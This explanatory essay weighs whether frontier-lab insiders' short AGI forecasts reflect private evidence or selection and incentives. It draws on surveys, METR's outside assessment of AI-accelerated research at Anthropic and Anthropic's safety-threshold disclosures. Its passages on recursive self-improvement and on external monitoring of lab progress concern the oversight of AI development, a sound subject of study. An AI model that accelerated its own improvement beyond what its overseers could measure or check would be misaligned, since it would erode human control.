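# Do researchers at frontier AI labs know that AGI is near? How to weigh insiders' forecasts

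## What the argument says, and how far insiders and outsiders differ

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Researchers have never agreed on a precise test for it, so a forecast of its arrival means little without the forecaster's definition. People in the field call such a forecast a timeline. Ideally a timeline gives a probability for each date, though most public ones name a single year or a range. Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An insider is a current employee or leader of one of these labs.

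Heads of frontier labs tend to expect AGI within a few years. In a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, put such forecasts at one to four years, while the latest large survey of AI researchers they cite put even odds at 2047. Some people think outsiders should treat that difference as evidence. Their reasoning goes like this:

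1. Insiders forecast earlier dates than well-informed outsiders do.
2. Insiders see relevant evidence that outsiders lack, such as unreleased models and internal results.
3. That evidence is what makes the insiders' dates earlier.
4. So outsiders should move their own dates towards the insiders'.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that insiders forecast early dates because of what they have seen at the labs. Suppose an engineer expected AGI by 2030 before joining a lab, joined for that reason, and still expects it by 2030. She has seen things outsiders have not, but they did not produce her forecast. An outsider can learn from her at most that nothing inside the lab has changed her mind.

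The rival explanation is that labs attract people who already expect AGI soon, and that those people gain money, recruits and attention when others come to expect it too. If this explains the whole gap between insiders' and outsiders' forecasts, the gap would exist even if the labs' private results contained nothing that would surprise outsiders.

### Who makes the argument

An early version of the argument appeared in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published a book-length essay called "Situational Awareness". Aschenbrenner forecast AGI by 2027, meaning AI that could do complex knowledge work at or above human level, largely by extrapolating from the progress between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4 models. Where public evidence was thin, Aschenbrenner appealed to insiders' views. High-quality training text seemed likely to run out, and part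 of Aschenbrenner's answer, according to Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), was that insiders were optimistic about getting around the problem.

Kannegieter called this faith, not a solution. He acknowledged that the labs might have secret breakthroughs, but noted that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had recently said the company's unreleased models were not far ahead of the free ones. He wanted any such results published so that others could check them.

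*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. It opens by noting that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. It lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed the scenario, along with trend extrapolation and wargames.

By November 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, had just reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and many readers moved their timelines earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) used the argument to criticize these readers for not doing so sooner. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Mowshowitz wrote that people with the private information "were already shouting from the rooftops" that it implied short timelines, so readers should have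 assumed that alarm was the standard reaction to seeing it.

This version is stronger than Aschenbrenner's because it uses the insiders' testimony in place of the evidence, so nobody has to wait for publication. Mowshowitz can also point to METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial speed-up, as a case where discounting the testimony went badly. But the reproach assumes that the insiders were shouting because of what they had seen, and people who joined the labs already alarmed would have been shouting as well.

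*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes company leaders as "obviously selected to be bullish on AI" and keen to raise funds, but also as the people with the best view of the next generation of systems. Its writer guesses that progress will be slower than the leaders expect, but maybe only by a few years.

### What the leaders forecast

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away, or between late 2028 and late 2029. He sets a high bar for AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports that he expects it to think consistently and propose original ideas, unlike today's models (*«Це вже скоро»: глава Google DeepMind змінив прогноз щодо появи загального ШІ*, 2026). He has also suggested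 an "Einstein Test", described by Kanchwala in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, which would give a system only what physicists knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity.

*从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 澎湃新闻, traces how quickly Hassabis's forecast changed over the year. In April 2026 he saw a very good chance of AGI within five years. In June he said three to five years, give or take one, and by October he said two to three. Between June and October, the early end of his range moved up by about eight months and the late end by about twenty, so most of the change came from his no longer allowing for slower outcomes.

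澎湃新闻 attributes this partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company Hassabis also runs, which published a technical report on its main system in February 2026. If that account is accurate, at least some of his reasons were available to outsiders. He may have others that he cannot discuss.

Seven weeks before that interview, another insider, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, suggested that AGI might already be here. He told reporters at the launch of the company's GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), who collects the briefing remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a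 marketing term.

Brockman and Hassabis probably agree on most of what current models can do, but they disagree about what counts as AGI. Because of that disagreement, averaging their answers would give a date that neither of them believes in and that doesn't correspond to any definition of AGI they have given.

### Leaders and staff

Only a handful of executives give interviews, and their employees do not necessarily agree with them. In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examined Anthropic's forecast that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Anthropic uses the term for systems that are at or above Nobel-winner level in most fields and can work alone on long tasks. In a footnote, Greenblatt wrote that the only people he knew of at Anthropic who expected it that soon were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Jack Clark, a co-founder.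 He thought many others there expected it only somewhat later.

That is one person's impression, now a year old, but it still bears on the argument. Anthropic's researchers presumably see much of the internal evidence that Amodei sees, and if that evidence settled the date, their forecasts should be close to his. Sarma and colleagues observe the same of the field at large, where people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Greenblatt's remark is a reason not to read a chief executive's date as the staff's date. But "somewhat later" than early 2027 is still far earlier than mid-century, so the remark does not close the gap between labs and outsiders.

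The most direct comparison of insiders and outsiders comes from interviews that Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) conducted in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier labs (the study counts Meta and xAI among these), and four had left such labs. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the remaining five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

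The interviewers asked how AI might come to automate AI research, and whether a clear, continuous path led there or large obstacles stood in the way. They did not ask for an AGI date. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path made of incremental improvements. Academics' views varied more, and more of them named obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. One PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can tell beforehand which ideas those will be. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

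The 25 agreed more about the stakes. Twenty counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. They split over how hard the remaining steps are, which matters for timelines but is not itself a date forecast.

Two details bear on whether private evidence explains the split. First, the four former lab researchers held mixed views, although they had once had inside access. Their knowledge may be out of date, or doubters may be more likely to leave, and four people are too few to show which. Second, one of them attributed the labs' confidence to first-hand experience of the pace of progress. He said people inside remember what the models were like two and four years earlier, and which objections turned out to be false. Much of that record is public, so on this account insiders differ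 from outsiders in having lived through it rather than in knowing a secret result.

The study can support the direction of the gap but not its size. The sample was not random, since ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations and professional contacts, and 86% of the people invited did not take part. Field developed the coding categories alone, without a second person checking them, and used Anthropic's Claude model to sort the transcripts for the comparison of clear paths and obstacles. With seven people in one group and nine in the other, reclassifying a couple of interviews would change the result.

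### What the surveys say about dates

Dates have to come from larger surveys and forecasting projects. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed thousands of people who had published AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The panel's latest AGI dates are in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute's report on the eighth wave. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, pools its users' predictions.

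| Forecasters | When | What has to arrive | Forecast | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of AI papers | 2023 | Machines that outperform humans at every task | 50% by 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| The same authors | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | A four-part test that includes robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
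| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Agreement among most panellists that AGI exists | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest, but it is a useful warning that wording can affect forecasts. Respondents gave a median of 2047 for when machines could do every task, but their median for the full automation of labour was 69 years later. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference, because automating labour requires companies to deploy the machines as well as build them. 80,000 Hours still finds the gap hard to explain, because an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, and suspects that some respondents did not think carefully about the questions. The answers were also unstable over time,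 since the 2047 median was 13 years earlier than the one from a 2022 survey.

LEAP's definition is much more exact. AGI must be commercially available and must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The headline median of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century, which the panel considers 80% likely. Multiplying that 80% by the conditional figures gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% some years after 2050. These figures are approximate because the medians of two separate answers need not fit together exactly.

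Hassabis's statement from April 2026 is the fairest to compare with LEAP's forecasts, because LEAP was polling experts in the same weeks. He saw a very good chance of AGI by about spring 2031, while the experts' answers imply a chance below 20%. LEAP's conditions on price and commercial release explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that the vast majority of forecasts from the panel's early waves "fall far short" of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Neither comparison shows which side is wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that experts had underestimated the pace of progress and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

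The gap is much smaller when the outsiders are Metaculus users, who have no special access to the labs. Their even-odds date of 2033 is about four years later than Hassabis's October forecast, whereas LEAP's is more than twenty years later. The Metaculus test also requires robotic skills that Hassabis's definition leaves out. But Metaculus users chose to spend their time forecasting AI, and 80,000 Hours suspects that this skews their dates early. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on which outsiders are used for comparison, and that choice introduces its own selection effect, a distortion that arises when something linked to people's opinions affects whose opinions are counted.

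No large public survey appears to give a separate AGI date for lab staff. LEAP comes closest, because its panel includes technical staff from frontier companies, but it groups them with others in the industry. When the institute described the panel in 2025, 20 of its 76 industry members worked at five leading AI companies, one of which was the chipmaker Nvidia. Across the first three waves, the institute found almost no systematic differences between industry members, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20.

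The panel includes too few lab employees to show that they think like everyone else. If all 20 company employees had given earlier dates than every other industry member, the group's median would still have fallen about a third of the way through the other 56 members' dates, counting from the earliest. Opinions on this panel vary so widely that a comparison between groups could easily miss a shift of that size. The ninth wave, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes and other harms, so the spring 2026 figures remain the panel's most recent on AGI.

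## Estimate what insiders can see that outsiders cannot

Private evidence can explain insiders' earlier dates only if there is enough of it and it stays private for long enough. In *How useful is the information you get*, a May 2026 post for Redwood Research, Buck and Anders tried to quantify this. They compared two advantages that Buck, who narrates the post, might have. He could join a frontier lab and learn everything an employee normally learns there, or he could learn now everything he would otherwise know in n months, including industry rumours. Buck guessed that the two would be equally useful if n were 2.5, which he says is close to the median answer of the lab staff he has asked.

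The figure is a rough estimate of the information lead, or how many months earlier an insider learns something than a well-informed outsider does. Buck is an outsider who talks to lab researchers all the time and occasionally hears what sound like leaks, so most readers are further behind than he is.

He was also asking what information would help him make AI go well, rather than what would help him predict when AGI will arrive. He thinks the most important thing insiders know is how labs train models to behave safely and what goes wrong when they do, most of which has little to do with timelines. He ranks early knowledge of models' capabilities second and secret algorithms last, although a forecaster would probably want those two most. Insiders' lead on timelines over someone as well connected as Buck could therefore be shorter than 2.5 months.

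### The cases behind the estimate

OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text, about seven months before releasing the model. Insiders had a lead of about ten months on o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. An early version known as Q* existed by November 2023, and OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. The lead on test results was much shorter for Claude Mythos. Anthropic did not release the model publicly, but it published evaluation results a month after deploying it internally. Buck and Anders think competition has pushed labs to release models soon after finishing them, so they expect fewer leads as long as those for GPT-4 and o1.

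They see less of an advantage in algorithms, because models that anyone can download are not far behind the labs' own. There have been exceptions, such as the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew before Google DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data.

Employees also miss a lot. They mainly see their own company's secrets and hear about competitors through the same gossip as everyone else. Labs also keep some projects from their own staff, though Buck guesses that a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and an outside researcher doesn't. The public reaction to ChatGPT surprised even the people who had built it. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most people expected, including staff at American labs.

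One reply is that these cases measure the insiders' lead from too late a point. Labs work on ideas for years, and an employee can see a method attract people and computing power long before there is a model to release. That lead could easily exceed 2.5 months. But during those years insiders don't know whether the idea will work either. A promising project is much weaker evidence than a good result, so it should move a forecast less.

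Buck and Anders warn that insiders' lead could grow when it matters most. If AI were speeding up a lab's research, the lab might get far enough ahead that it no longer needed to release its best models quickly. Two months of secrecy would also hide more progress than it does today.

A mild version of this had appeared by August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed a model it was keeping for internal use. The model was 1.5 points ahead on the company's capability index, which is roughly a month of progress. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suspects this understates the lead. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, the internal model scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

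### What METR found at Anthropic

In the same month, Anthropic began showing its internal data to METR, an outside group. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

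METR wanted to measure AI R&D acceleration, which is how much faster AI capabilities improve because AI helps with the research. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

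That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that it covers only the error in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that this might be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

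Most of the team concluded, from this and from evidence they could not publish, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up over the next year.

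Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told the evaluators it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

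The public therefore still has to rely on testimony, but METR's is better than a lab executive's. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and its team had not expected a large speed-up. But it has some ties to the company. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. On balance, the assessment is good evidence that Anthropic's staff had private reasons to think progress was speeding up, though it does not give a date for AGI.

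Outsiders can work out some of what the redactions hide. Cotra (2026) works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report when she did so in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capabilities depend on training compute and algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute also grows as before, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times.

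Cotra raises this to around ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Her figure is close to staff's informal estimates of their own speed-up. The match is encouraging, but the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions, and she says much higher or lower figures are plausible.

### Anthropic's two versions of its August report

METR could also compare what Anthropic knew with what it told the public. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied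 a speedup by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

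The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold. Outsiders learned this about three months later, when METR published its review on 5 November. That delay is close to Buck's 2.5 months, and it would presumably have been longer if Anthropic had not given METR access.

### Google DeepMind's account

By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

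Then, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors. That loose use of the term covers ordinary coding help as well as AI that does the research itself. Progress may have sped up between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have been describing the same assistance more enthusiastically. The October account deserves more weight for now because it came with measurements.

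The two labs may also be in different positions. *My picture of the present in AI*, a Redwood Research post, expected AI to speed up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially less at Google DeepMind than at either. If so, what insiders see depends on which lab they work for.

Demis Hassabis shortened his forecast to two to three years in the same month that his lab, Google DeepMind, reported no significant speed-up, so he was apparently not responding to an acceleration there. He may have had other reasons, such as a new research result.

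### How far the newest models move a date

Suppose AGI is six years away at the old rate of progress. If progress is now faster and stays at its new rate, the remaining time is six years divided by the speed-up. That is 3.5 years at 1.7 times the old rate, or 3.2 years at 1.9 times.

The difference between those two speeds roughly reflects what Anthropic knew and the public didn't. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had already published an estimate of about 1.7 in the system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) for a Claude Haiku model. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. In this example, seeing those models moves the date by about four months. The table shows the same calculation for other distances and includes METR's estimate of 1.4, which is based on all developers' models.

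| Distance to AGI at the old rate | Years left at 1.4 times | Years left at 1.7 times | Years left at 1.9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 6 years | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| 12 years | 8.6 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

Uncertainty about the distance to AGI matters much more. If one forecaster thinks AGI is twelve years away at the old rate of progress and another thinks it is six, then at 1.9 times that rate the first should expect it 3.2 years later than the second. We can't use the index to tell which of them is right, because nobody knows what score corresponds to AGI, so an employee who knows the latest score exactly can be as unsure about the distance as anyone else.

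The four months apply only to someone who already believed that the faster rate would last. A reader who saw only public models could have argued that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that progress had since returned to its old pace. On that view, AGI would still be six years away. The internal models made a lasting change look more likely, and a reader persuaded by them would have shortened their forecast from six years to 3.2. This is probably the strongest public evidence that inside knowledge can matter.

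The example also simplifies by holding the speed of research constant, whereas better AI may increase it further. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Some of the redacted evidence concerned bottlenecks, so it may also bear on whether the acceleration compounds. Anthropic's private information could therefore be worth more than four months.

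### Why a head start should not shorten forecasts on average

Suppose an outsider gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and is about to see a lab's internal results. She thinks there is a 40% chance they will be impressive, in which case she would raise her forecast to 45%. For her forecasts to be consistent, disappointing results would have to lower it to 20%, because 40% of 45 plus 60% of 20 is 30. If she expected to end up above 30% on average, she should raise her forecast now.

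Insiders get news early, but that alone is no reason to expect their forecast dates for AGI to be earlier, because some of the news is bad. Buck and Anders believe OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on long tasks would not produce massive gains on its own. In reinforcement learning, a model practises and gets rewards for success. An insider who had been counting on this method should have moved to a later date while outsiders were still hopeful.

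Insiders may at times have good news that outsiders haven't heard, and then their dates should be earlier. But if that news reaches outsiders in two or three months, the gap should soon close. If insiders' dates stay earlier for years, the gap needs another explanation. Perhaps outsiders keep underestimating progress, in which case they should shorten their timelines now, as the woman in the example should if she expects good news. Or perhaps insiders are biased, and their early dates keep passing without AGI.

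The reaction to METR's assessment fits the first explanation. Cotra called it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But one surprise does not establish a pattern, and this one concerned the pace of research rather than the arrival of AGI.

### Disagreement among people who have seen the evidence

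Greenblatt's impression is that many people at Anthropic expected powerful AI later than their chief executive did, so the private evidence there is probably not decisive. The amount of disagreement also gives a rough idea of how strong that evidence can be. The usual measure of strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose two employees initially give AGI by 2030 a 10% and a 50% chance. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 would bring them to about 92% and 99%, so they would nearly agree. A ratio of three would leave them at 25% and 75%.

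The evidence about insiders looks more like the second case. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and that METR's team was not unanimous even about the overall rate. According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research. Buck and Anders found a similar split over safety. Inside information had moderately changed some lab employees' views, while others said it had made little difference.

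This argument has limits. Labs keep secrets from their own staff, so two employees who disagree may not have seen the same evidence, and people can be slow to change their minds even when the evidence is strong. Insiders can also disagree about the size of an effect while agreeing on its direction. METR would not have been surprised by progress at 1.3 times the old rate, and even at that speed an AGI six years away would arrive about 17 months sooner.

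## Adjust for who joins the labs and what they gain from short forecasts

Outsiders can treat an insider's forecast as evidence too, with its own likelihood ratio. That ratio depends on how often insiders would forecast short timelines even if AGI were far off, and they might do so often for three reasons.

Insiders may forecast AGI sooner than outsiders because of selection and incentives, rather than because they know more. Selection affects who joins a lab, who stays and who speaks in public. The incentives include money, recruits, a higher share price and political influence. Honest error can also make insiders' forecasts too short. For example, an engineer may overestimate how much AI speeds up her own work, and so expect AGI too early.

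Unlike selection into the labs, incentives give people a reason to exaggerate. But selection can skew the forecasts even if every insider is sincere, so outsiders still have to ask how much weight the forecasts deserve.

### What a biased witness is worth

Suppose a reader gives short timelines a 30% chance, and insiders would say "short" 90% of the time if timelines were short and 30% of the time if they were long. In 1,000 such cases, timelines would be short in 300, and insiders would say so in 270 of them. They would also say "short" in 210 of the 700 cases where timelines were long. Hearing "short" would therefore raise the reader's estimate to 270 out of 480, or 56%.

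If labs mostly attract people who already expect AGI soon, insiders could sincerely say "short" 70% of the time even when AGI is not near. That would produce 490 false alarms instead of 210, so the reader's estimate should rise only to 270 out of 760, or 36%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 3 to about 1.3.

In that selected group, an insider's doubts about short timelines are stronger evidence than an insider's agreement. In an illustrative case, insiders would say "long" 10% of the time if timelines were short and 30% of the time if they were long. A reader who gave short timelines a 30% chance should then lower it to 12.5% after hearing an insider say "long". Nobody has measured the real probabilities.

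Collecting forecasts from many colleagues at one lab does little to make up for the weakness of each forecast, because they aren't independent. Ten independent witnesses with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 each would take the reader from 30% to 84%, and a hundred would leave practically no doubt. But colleagues have seen many of the same results, discussed them with each other and come through the same hiring process, so misleading results can mislead all of them at once. Their agreement is good evidence that none of them has badly misreported what the lab knows, but it adds little about whether AGI is near. Staff at rival labs are somewhat more independent because they see different internal results, though the labs recruit from much the same pool.

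### Whether the belief came before the job

Shane Legg published his forecast before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. At the end of 2009, he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. He gave 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the average, and a 90% chance that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. He relied on public information about supercomputer growth, neuroscience and early work in deep learning. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he had formed the view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

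A commenter on the 2009 post asked why other well-informed people disagreed. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields had similar estimates, but he acknowledged that there was "quite likely a selection bias here". He also told TIME that he would often bring up how soon AGI could arrive to see how people reacted, because he considered being comfortable with such ideas "an important quality". If he hired by that standard, he would have added to the selection bias, and DeepMind's staff would have leaned towards short timelines from the start.

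On 25 November 2026, Legg gave a provisional 65% chance that "minimal AGI" would arrive before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. He uses the term for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In an earlier interview, covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he put the chance at 50% and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

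Legg may have learned something about timelines from working at a lab, even though his dates have hardly moved in 17 years. His 2009 forecast put roughly 7% on the year 2027 and left about half the probability for dates after 2026. If he had learned nothing since then except that AGI had not arrived, he should now give it about a 14% chance of arriving before 2028. Moving from 14% to his current 65% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 11. Much of that evidence must be public, since anyone can use the released models, and minimal AGI may be a lower bar than the one he had in mind in 2009. Selection therefore explains why someone with Legg's views was at DeepMind, but not why he has become so confident about the next year.

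### People who have left

Former employees no longer need to please an employer, although some keep their shares and others start competing companies. Andrej Karpathy, who left OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away, and Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, notes that he had in mind an agent that could work like an employee or an intern. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who left to start another AI company, expected an AI that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years, according to the technology news site The Information.

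Others kept their short timelines after leaving OpenAI, including Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. Field and colleagues interviewed four former lab researchers, who were also divided.

When people still forecast that AGI is near after leaving a lab, that is evidence against the idea that insiders only say what their employers want to hear. It doesn't count against selection, though, because whatever drew them to a lab may still shape their views. Karpathy's doubts deserve more weight by the arithmetic above, since labs presumably employ few people who think as he does. But he spoke just as the acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic was beginning, and he was no longer at OpenAI to see what its newest models could do.

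### Whether the money matches

A lab whose leaders expect AGI within a few years should be buying computing power on a scale that only very fast growth could pay for, and Anthropic is doing so. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had $895.4 billion of compute commitments, against $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. The company can't meet them from savings, since it had about $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

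Executives who privately expected AI to stall would be unlikely to sign such contracts, even with investors' money. The contracts and Todd's finding that company leaders' recent forecasts were only slightly too optimistic both count against the most cynical view of their incentives, that short timelines are purely for show. But the contracts are weaker evidence about AGI itself. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to about $68 billion by the third quarter, and a company growing that fast might sign the same contracts even if it expected only coding tools that fell well short of AGI.

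Anthropic's decision not to buy even more computing capacity suggests that Dario Amodei is unsure when powerful AI will arrive, but he may still believe it is close. In a December 2025 interview that Fortune (2026) later quoted, he said "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", because revenue shows up in black on an income statement and a data centre in red. He was describing how he had learned to run a business, and did not mention timelines. Still, someone with short timelines could reasonably act the same way. A lab that buys enough capacity for AGI in 2027 and gets AGI in 2029 may run out of money in between, so even a leader who thinks 2027 more likely than not has reason to hold back.

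The third quarter also shows a cost of buying too little compute. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute and went from a $974 million operating profit to a $567 million loss. It had apparently not ordered enough in advance, which doesn't fit well with the accusation that it exaggerates how fast demand for AI will grow.

The financial stake in sounding confident is also large. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, Anthropic offered about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that many lab researchers think mainly about superintelligence, while the labs have to raise another $20 billion every year and manage investors' expectations. If that is right, incentives should distort executives' public forecasts more than their researchers'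 private ones.

### Statements that could cost the speaker

Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so companies have more reason to be careful there than in interviews. Anthropic first wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. When it announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold, it based that conclusion on its expectations and overall progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, where Anthropic wrote that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing covers the company's expectations for its research.

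The insider-knowledge argument relies on insiders having seen something, but Anthropic described its conclusion as partly a forecast in a case where a mistake could have serious consequences. Outsiders should give that forecast some weight because the company has data they lack, but less weight than they would give an observed doubling.

A prospectus has its own biases. Lawyers worry about undisclosed risks as well as exaggerated claims, so they have a reason to announce a threshold early. Investors may also welcome faster research. Mowshowitz thinks the filing makes recursive self-improvement ("closing the loop") the core of Anthropic's business plan and plays down the danger.

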